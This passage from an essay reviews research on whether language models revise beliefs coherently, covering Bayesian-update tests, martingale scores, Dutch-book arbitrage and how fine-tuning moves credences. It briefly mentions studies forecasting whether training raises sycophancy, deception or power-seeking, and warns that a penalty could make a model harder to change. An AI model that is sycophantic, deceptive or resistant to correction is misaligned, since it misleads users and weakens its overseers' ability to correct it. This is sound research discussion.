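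In one of their examples, the model has to complete the sentence "My favourite author is", with William Shakespeare and Jane Austen among the options. The evidence is a statement that the speaker prefers reading social observers. The model's belief is the probability it gives to the words of each name. Writing c₁ and c₂ for the two names and x for the evidence, the researchers compare

expected update = log [P(x given c₁) / P(x given c₂)]

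with

observed update = log [P(c₁ given x) / P(c₂ given x)] − log [P(c₁) / P(c₂)].

Bayes' theorem requires the observed and expected updates to be equal. All the terms come from the model itself, so the test doesn't require its opinions to be accurate. The researchers made 6,460 such comparisons for each model, across ten categories. They measured how closely the two updates were correlated, and the gradient, which is how much the observed update rises for each unit of expected update.

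| Model | Parameters (billions) | Updates in the same direction | Correlation | Gradient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 0.14 | 64.4% | 0.477 | 0.351 |
| GPT-2 | 1.61 | 67.9% | 0.595 | 0.329 |
| Llama 3 | 1.24 | 73.8% | 0.658 | 0.381 |
| Llama 3 | 8.03 | 74.7% | 0.739 | 0.457 |
| Qwen 2.5 | 3.09 | 74.3% | 0.667 | 0.390 |
| Qwen 2.5 | 14.77 | 75.8% | 0.743 | 0.482 |

Larger models did better, and across all the models the correlation in the table rose closely with the logarithm of model size (r = 0.906). But every gradient was well below the ideal value of 1. Suppose the larger Llama model assigns equal probability to Austen and Shakespeare, and is then given a text to which it assigns four times as much probability if it comes from an admirer of Austen as if it comes from an admirer of Shakespeare. By Bayes' theorem, its probability for Austen should rise to 0.80, but with a gradient of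 0.457 it would rise to only about 0.65.

The correlation doesn't capture this shortfall, since a model that always moved a tenth as far as it should would have a perfect correlation. Imran and colleagues chose it because measuring the size of the error has a worse flaw. If a model gives every word the same probability, its actual and expected updates are both zero, so its error is zero too. They suggest that this flaw may be why an earlier study by other researchers found no improvement from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4.

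Noise may account for part of the shortfall. The probability of a sentence depends on its phrasing as well as its meaning, so the expected updates contain errors, which pull the gradient towards zero. For the larger Qwen model, a correlation of 0.743 means independent noise can make up at most 45 per cent of the variation in the expected updates. Correcting for that much noise would raise the gradient from 0.48 to about 0.87, so some underreaction would remain.

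Word order also complicates the test. The expected update comes from texts that put the author's name before the evidence, and the observed update from texts that put it after. A language model need not give these texts matching probabilities, just as it need not give "heads, tails" the same probability as "tails, heads." Imran and colleagues therefore test whether a model's probabilities for text behave like credences about one speaker's tastes. A low gradient could mean that the model updates badly, or that these probabilities are a poor measure of its beliefs.

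Coin flips avoid most of these difficulties because the correct update is easy to calculate. In *Enough Coin Flips Can Make LLMs Act Bayesian*, Gupta, Corona and colleagues (2025) found that models often began with biased expectations about a coin but then broadly followed Bayesian updating. They attribute the remaining errors mainly to the starting expectations. Suppose a model begins as if it had already seen eight heads and two tails, so its probability of heads is 0.80. That probability should fall to 13/20 = 0.65 after ten real flips with five heads, and to 58/110, or about 0.53, after 100 flips with 50 heads. An observer would see it fall towards 0.50 even though every update was correct.

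Gupta and colleagues also found that flips in the prompt outweighed an explicit statement of the coin's bias. Whether this is a mistake depends on how far the model should trust the statement. Someone told that a coin lands heads 70 per cent of the time has reason to change her forecast after a run of tails only if she thinks the statement could be wrong.

How the test presents the flips may also matter. One version in *BayesBench* (2026) gives each flip in a separate message and repeats the totals in the last message, before the model makes its prediction. A model could answer correctly from the totals alone, so a correct answer would not show that it had revised its belief at each flip.

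### Overreaction to experimental results

*LLM Sequential Decision Making Under Uncertainty in Biochemical Domains* (Akke, Yang and colleagues, 2026) applied the Martingale Score to newer models in a more realistic setting. It tested GPT-5.4, Sonnet 4.6, Kimi K2.5, Qwen3.5 and GLM-4.7 on problems such as finding the best ingredients for a chemical reaction. In each of ten rounds, a model proposed a batch of experiments and then received their results from a table of real measurements.

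The researchers estimated the model's beliefs in two ways. A judge model read the model's reasoning and assigned each option, such as a particular solvent, a probability of belonging to the best combination. The researchers also calculated probabilities from how often each option appeared in the proposed batch. Across 13,484 pieces of reasoning, the correlation between the two sets of probabilities was 0.76.

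Noise in the first reading lowers the slope, so Akke and colleagues corrected for it, and they made a similar correction to the test that compares the movement of beliefs with the fall in uncertainty. After both corrections, the slope was negative and movement exceeded the fall in uncertainty at every step. These results are the opposite of what He and colleagues found, and Akke and colleagues conclude that the models overreact to incoming data. The pattern held when they replaced the chemical names with generic labels, and when they disguised the whole task as a choice among unrelated things such as cars, animals and trees.

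Both signs of overreaction can also come from overconfident starting beliefs, even if every update is correct. The timing gives this explanation some support. Before the first results, the models had only their prior knowledge, and their beliefs moved about three times as much after those results as they did later. In the disguised task, they had no useful prior knowledge, so any strong initial preference was overconfident. Akke and colleagues had the complete results for most of the problems, so it would be possible to check whether options with a high initial probability were the best ones as often as that probability implied.

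A model's choice of experiments is also an imperfect guide to its beliefs. A chemist who has no idea which of twelve solvents is best can still test only a few at a time. If she tests five this week and others the next, she will seem to have lost confidence in the first five, even though she may not have changed her mind about any of them. The researchers reduce this problem by smoothing the probabilities taken from the batches, and report that the judge often gave substantial probability to options the model had not chosen. But the judge read the same reasoning that led to the choice, so the agreement between the two measures is weaker support than if they were independent.

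### Different changes, different expectations

The experiments measured different changes and compared them with different things, so their findings do not necessarily conflict. A model can both stick to its opinions and overreact to evidence, and its updates can be both too small and broadly Bayesian.

| Study | What changed the credence | How the researchers measured it | What they compared it with |
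|---|---|---|---|
| Falck and colleagues | Data the model made up | Results in its continuations | The same model's results at other positions |
| Kim and colleagues | Answers the model had already written | Probabilities of answer letters | The same model's probabilities at later positions |
| He and colleagues | The model's own reasoning | A judge's ratings | No predictable change across many questions |
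| Imran and colleagues | A sentence of evidence | Probabilities of phrases | An update calculated from the same model's probabilities |
| Gupta and colleagues | Coin flips in the prompt | Predictions about the coin | The Bayesian calculation |
| Akke and colleagues | Results of experiments | A judge's ratings and the model's choices | No predictable change across many options |

A single model could produce all of these results. On He and colleagues' questions, it might start cautiously and grow more confident as it reasoned, which would give a positive score. In a chemistry task, it might become too confident in one solvent as it reasoned, then drop that solvent when the first results came in, which would give a negative score. It might also respond sensibly to simple counts of heads and tails, while the probabilities it gave to phrases shifted too little because they depend so much on wording.

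The comparisons also differ in how much they reveal about inconsistency. Imran and colleagues compare a model's response with its own assessment of the evidence, so a mismatch is a conflict among the model's probabilities, provided those probabilities represent its beliefs. Akke and colleagues and He and colleagues use averages over many cases, so their results also depend on the models' starting credences. None of the six experiments elicits a model's prediction of its later credence, so none tests reflection directly.

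Most of these results also come from models that have since been replaced. Akke and colleagues tested more recent systems, including a March 2026 version of GPT-5.4, but gave them experimental data, so their study does not show whether current models still become more entrenched when they reason without new evidence.

None of the six follows a model's forecast of a real event from day to day as news arrives. He and colleagues used real forecasting questions, but they studied only the changes that came from reasoning and left outside evidence to later work. One difficulty they mention is that a model searching for evidence might find the answer itself. If it reads who won an election, its credence in that result should jump to nearly 1, which would reveal little about how it weighs uncertain news.

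## Do the criteria apply to changes made by training?

Almost all the experiments so far left the model's weights fixed while it read or reasoned, but training changes them. In ordinary fine-tuning, a program shows the model a text, measures the probability the model assigned to each next word, and adjusts every weight slightly to make those words more probable. It then repeats the process with the next text.

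A toy model with one weight, z, shows how training differs from conditioning. Suppose the model answers "yes" to a question with probability p = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᶻ), and a training text gives the answer "yes". A training step of size 1 changes z to z + (1 − p). If p starts at 0.5, one step raises it to 0.62, and ten steps on the same text raise it to 0.91. An agent that conditioned on the text would learn nothing from reading it a tenth time. How far training moves a model depends partly on the size and number of the steps, which are not evidence about the question.

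Training is the clearest case of a black-box update for the model. The model usually doesn't choose the texts, and a separate program calculates the nudge. Even with the texts and a copy of its own weights, it might have no faster way to find the result than to run the training. The doctor knows that she is about to talk to her colleague, but a model may have no beliefs about its coming training.

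### Later self, successor or product?

If the trained model is the same agent at a later time, the model's forecasts of its credences after training should satisfy reflection. Suppose a model has a credence of 0.5 in a claim X. It assigns probability 0.7 to training raising that credence to 0.9 and probability 0.3 to training lowering it to 0.1. Its expected credence after training is 0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.1 = 0.66, which is 0.16 higher than its current credence, so the model violates the martingale property.

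A bettor can turn this gap into a sure gain with the same trades that exploited an inductor's expected price rise. Before training, he buys a ticket on X from the model for $0.50. He also sells the model a second ticket for $0.66, which will pay an amount in dollars equal to the model's credence in X after training. After training, he sells the first ticket back to the model for that same amount, uses the money to pay what he owes on the second, and keeps the $0.16 difference.

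One could object that training replaces one agent with another, so no constraint links their credences. The trained model may remember nothing of the earlier one, and may have different aims as well as different beliefs. The bettor has then traded with two parties, as he did with the husband and wife who disagreed about rain. This objection applies the time-slice view of rationality to training, and it has some force against requiring the trained model to follow the earlier model's conditional credences. But a training run consists of many small steps, and it is hard to say which one replaces one agent with another.

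The objection also excuses the credence of 0.5 only if that credence is consistent with the untrained model's conditional credences in X, given that training takes its credence to 0.9 and given that training takes it to 0.1. If those conditional credences are 0.9 and 0.1, the laws of probability require a present credence of 0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.1 = 0.66, so 0.5 is statically incoherent whether or not the trained model is the same agent. If they are 0.62 and 0.22, they are consistent with 0.5, since 0.7 × 0.62 + 0.3 × 0.22 = 0.50, and they imply only that training will make the model's successor overconfident.

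A model with no opinion about its training cannot violate reflection, so any constraint must apply to its designers, who choose the texts and the size of the steps. They can count a change as learning if they expect the trained model's credences to match how often its claims are true. For example, they would expect nine in ten of the claims to which it gives a credence of 0.9 to be true. By this standard, showing the toy model one sentence ten times is acceptable only if the designers think the sentence is about 91 per cent likely to be true.

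Much training has purposes other than learning, such as making a model polite, and may shift the model's credences as a side effect. *Predicting how model propensities generalize out of distribution* (Hunter, Terry et al., 2026) found that models changed in characteristic ways across many training runs, whichever trait the researchers were trying to strengthen. A rule that allowed only learning would forbid most training of this kind. A more workable rule would require designers to check that such training leaves the model's factual credences as accurate as before.

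### Can models forecast their own training?

Reflection is useful here only if models have informative expectations about what they will be like after training. In *Alignment Forecasting*, Chen, Lee and colleagues (2026) asked models whether fine-tuning on a given dataset would significantly increase a fault such as sycophancy or deception. The models saw 100 of the training examples and a description of the model to be fine-tuned. The researchers scored how often the models gave a higher probability to a case where the fault increased than to one where it did not, so guessing scores 0.5.

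Models forecasting their own training scored 0.448, slightly worse than guessing. Leading models forecasting from outside scored between 0.48 and 0.65. A system trained for the task reached 0.801, mainly by rating how broadly the data pushed a model towards bad behaviour. Chen and colleagues caution that the models forecasting themselves were weaker than the outside forecasters, so their low score may reflect a general lack of skill rather than poor self-knowledge.

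Hunter and colleagues asked three models how training on one trait, such as cooperation, would affect others, such as power-seeking. The models predicted the direction of change correctly 60 per cent of the time, compared with 64 per cent for Claude Opus 5.5 forecasting as an outside observer. For one of the three, Qwen3.5-9B, the rank correlation between its predictions and the actual changes was 0.23. The results of the same training in other models were a much better predictor, with a correlation of 0.71.

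The size of a change can be hard to forecast even when its direction is clear. *Reading the Tea Leaves, Again* (2026) tests forecasts of other models' training loss, which falls as a model fits its training text better. In one run, which passed over the same data ten times, the loss fell from 0.625 to 0.526. Claude Opus 5 predicted 0.535 when given only the earlier part of the curve, but 0.210 when also given a description of the run. Across 47 runs with repeated data, its forecasts with the description correctly assumed that repetition leads to memorization, but the median predicted fall was 2.71 times as large as the real one.

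Models seem to know more about their training after it than before. *Can LLMs Introspect?* (2026) describes an experiment that trained models on choices generated from random preferences, such as how much weight to give each feature of a product. The models never saw these preference weights. Their later reports of the weights correlated at about 0.5 with those driving their choices, and at about 0.75 after further training in accurate self-report. Models not trained on the choices could not guess the weights. The trained models might have been recalling a stored fact about themselves rather than observing how they decide, but either ability would help a model compare its credences before and after training.

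Models can be trained to forecast changes in their own answers, at least when those changes come from edits to the prompt. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) reports that this training substantially improved models' forecasts, including for a type of edit outside the training. Applying the same method to weight updates is more complicated because training a model to forecast itself also updates its weights. *Strangers to Themselves* (2026) found that fine-tuning models to predict their own behaviour also changed that behaviour. A forecast can therefore be right about the model as it was before this training but wrong about the trained model that makes the forecast.

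### A test across a weight update

Nobody seems to have published a test of the martingale property across a weight update. Chen and colleagues come closest, but they asked for forecasts of behaviour, not of credences. Another group, He and colleagues, measured changes during reasoning, with the weights fixed.

An experimenter could start with claims about events after the model's original training data ends. The experimenter tells the model that it will be fine-tuned on accurate news reports of those events, and shows it similar reports about other events. In separate sessions, the experimenter asks for the model's present credence in X, for the probability of each credence it might have after training, and for its credence in X given each of those. Suppose the model gives the numbers above, with a present credence of 0.5 and an expected later credence of 0.66. The reports depend on the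 facts, so the model has good reason to trust the result of the training. The gap of 0.16 is then a fault, although it doesn't show which of the answers is wrong.

The experimenter could then change one thing, telling the model that he will choose its training data by lot. With probability 0.7 he will train it on invented reports that X is true, and with probability 0.3 on invented reports that X is false. The forecast may be the same as before, but the trained credence would now carry no information about X. The model's credence should stay at 0.5 despite the gap between it and the forecast, as in the case of the person who is about to take the drug LSQ. A model that showed the same gap in both conditions would not be distinguishing learning from tampering.

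Finally, the experimenter should train copies of the model and measure their credences. A model that answers 0.5 whenever he asks about its later credence satisfies the martingale property, but if the trained copies end near 0.9 or 0.1, it failed to predict their credences. He would need to test many claims, because accurate reports can move each credence in only one direction. He should also fine-tune some copies on unrelated text to measure how much credences drift under any training, and repeat each question to measure noise.

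### Do trained-in facts spread?

Someone who conditions on a fact also revises every credence that depends on it. If a model learns that one mountain is higher than a second, and already knows the second is higher than a third, it should become more confident that the first is higher than the third. But training directly rewards only the words in the training text. Hunter and colleagues cite two studies (Berglund et al., 2024; Mayne et al., 2026) in which models failed to generalize to true beliefs they could have inferred from that text.

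Dragonevskiy fine-tuned a model with 1.5 billion parameters on factual questions and then looked for Dutch books among claims that were not in the training data. The model's accuracy on new facts rose from 55 to 86 per cent, but its credences in related claims became less consistent with each other.

| Claims the bettor combined | Guaranteed profit per unit staked, before | After |
|---|---|---|
| A claim and its negation (median) | 0.237 | 0.331 |
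| Two claims and their conjunction (mean) | 0.070 | 0.118 |
| A chain of comparisons (mean) | 0.004 | 0.020 |

Coherence on chains of comparisons worsened again in a second experiment with ten training runs. These results come from one small model and simple templates, but they show that a model can learn more facts while its credences become less coherent.

Other beliefs had wide effects, though not all of these followed logically from the belief. *Training language models on first-person reactions can instil the beliefs behind them* (2026) describes models trained, through conversations with a counsellor, to believe that they were worthless or worthy. The belief persisted in other roles. In the main comparisons, models trained to believe they were worthless were 12.5 to 15.3 percentage points less likely to state a need of their own, and 9.2 to 13.9 points more likely to stop after hearing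 that an answer was wrong. Their confidence and their accuracy in social reasoning also changed, but these changes depended on whether the trained belief was positive or negative, regardless of what it was about, which looks more like a change of mood than an inference.

### Training a model to revise well

Even if training is not a consistent revision, it could produce a model that revises consistently afterwards. Qiu, Sha and colleagues (2025), in *Bayesian Teaching Enables Probabilistic Reasoning in Large Language Models*, used a task in which an assistant, in each of five rounds, recommends one of three flights and then learns which one the user wanted. The standard was a program that applied Bayes' theorem to the user's possible preferences. The researchers fine-tuned some copies of each model on the correct choices and others on the program's recommendations, which were often wrong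 in early rounds.

| Accuracy after five rounds | Original | Trained on correct choices | Trained on the Bayesian program's guesses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | 37% | 61% | 76% |
| Llama 3 8B | 38% | 62% | 75% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 37% | 53% | 68% |

Random guessing would score 33 per cent, and the program scored 81. The model probably learned more from the program's guesses than from the right answers because the guesses reflect what the evidence supports at each stage, whereas the right answer in round one depends on preferences that nobody could yet know. The improvement carried over to hotel recommendations and online shopping, which were not part of the training.

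A model can imitate good recommendations without having good beliefs, so *Bayesian Fine-tuning Yields Language Models that are as Bayesian as their Beliefs Allow* (Tsvilodub, Waldis and colleagues, 2026) examines the internal activity of the same models. The researchers trained simple statistical readers, called probes, to recover the program's probabilities from that activity. The probes came closer to those probabilities in the model trained on Bayesian guesses than in the one trained on correct choices. When the researchers transferred beliefs from the first model to the second, the second agreed with the program more often, though still less than the first did. Training on Bayesian guesses therefore seems to have installed beliefs that the model uses, at least in part. This result covers only in-context updates and gives no reason to expect consistency across the next round of training.

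Rewarding accuracy can also reduce inconsistency. In *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning To Predict the Future*, Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025) used reinforcement learning to train Qwen3 models on forecasting questions generated from daily news, rewarding the models according to how their forecasts turned out. Andrews notes that this training reduced arbitrage violations on a separate set of linked questions, although it did not target them. This makes sense because accurate answers cannot conflict by much. If a model's credences in a claim and its negation are each within 0.05 of the truth, they must add up to between 0.90 and 1.10.

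Learning to predict text doesn't provide the same pressure. Dragonevskiy imagines a set of texts in which half the authors assert a claim and half deny it, and the two groups tend to write in different styles. Suppose those who assert it write 70 per cent of the formal texts and 30 per cent of the informal ones. A perfect predictor of text will then agree with the claim 70 per cent of the time when the question is formal and 30 per cent when it is informal. Both numbers are correct as predictions of text, but if they were used as prices for the same ticket, a bettor could buy at $0.30, sell at $0.70 and keep $0.40. More data or a larger model would only reproduce the difference more exactly.

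Andrews therefore suggests adding a penalty to training, equal to the largest profit a bettor could guarantee against the model's stated probabilities. A developer could calculate this penalty without knowing the correct answers, and so could use any number of invented questions. Andrews did not train a model with it, but Dragonevskiy tried a similar penalty on the 1.5-billion-parameter model. In two of four runs, the model became coherent but less accurate. This can happen if a model gives every claim a credence of 0.5, which rules out a Dutch book between a claim and its negation but doesn't tell the user which is more likely to be true.

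Dragonevskiy then added a term for accuracy, so that training minimized

loss = task loss + λ × guaranteed profit + μ × (p − t)²,

where p is the model's credence in a claim with a known answer and t is 1 if the claim is true and 0 if it is false. The task loss rewards correct answers to factual questions, and λ and μ set the strength of the other two terms. The median profit from a claim and its negation fell to 0.0015, compared with 0.282 after training on the task alone, and accuracy on new facts was about the same. Profit from asking the same question in two formats fell less, from 0.116 to 0.041. The method was less stable with a model of 7 billion parameters, where one run in four lost most of its factual accuracy.

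This penalty applies to credences at one time. A developer could add a later trade to penalize bad revisions in context. It would be riskier to penalize the gap between the credence a model forecasts it will have after training and the one it ends up with. The model could close that gap by forecasting better, but it could also do so by becoming harder to change, since a model whose credences never change satisfies the martingale property.

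### Consistent but wrong

Andrews lists "Coherence is not enough" as the proposal's first limitation, since a coherent agent's probabilities could be arbitrary. If a model were nearly certain that a dangerous drug is safe, interpreted every report of harm as a coincidence, and conditioned perfectly on each report, no Dutch book would reveal the mistake.

Moving incoherent credences to the nearest coherent ones reduces their total squared error whatever the truth is, by at least the squared distance moved, but the gain in accuracy may be tiny. If the person with credences of 0.75 in A and 0.30 in its negation moves to 0.725 and 0.275, her error falls by only 0.00125, from 0.1525 to 0.15125 if A is true and from 1.0525 to 1.05125 if it is false.

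Training for consistency could even hide gaps in a model's knowledge. Dragonevskiy found that, before any such training, the 7-billion-parameter model was almost perfectly coherent about capital cities. Its knowledge of mountains and rivers was more limited, and a bettor could typically gain more than 0.4 per unit staked on its comparisons of them. A user who asked about two mountains in different ways would have seen conflicting answers and had reason to check them. If a penalty makes the answers agree without teaching the model which mountain is higher, the user loses that warning.
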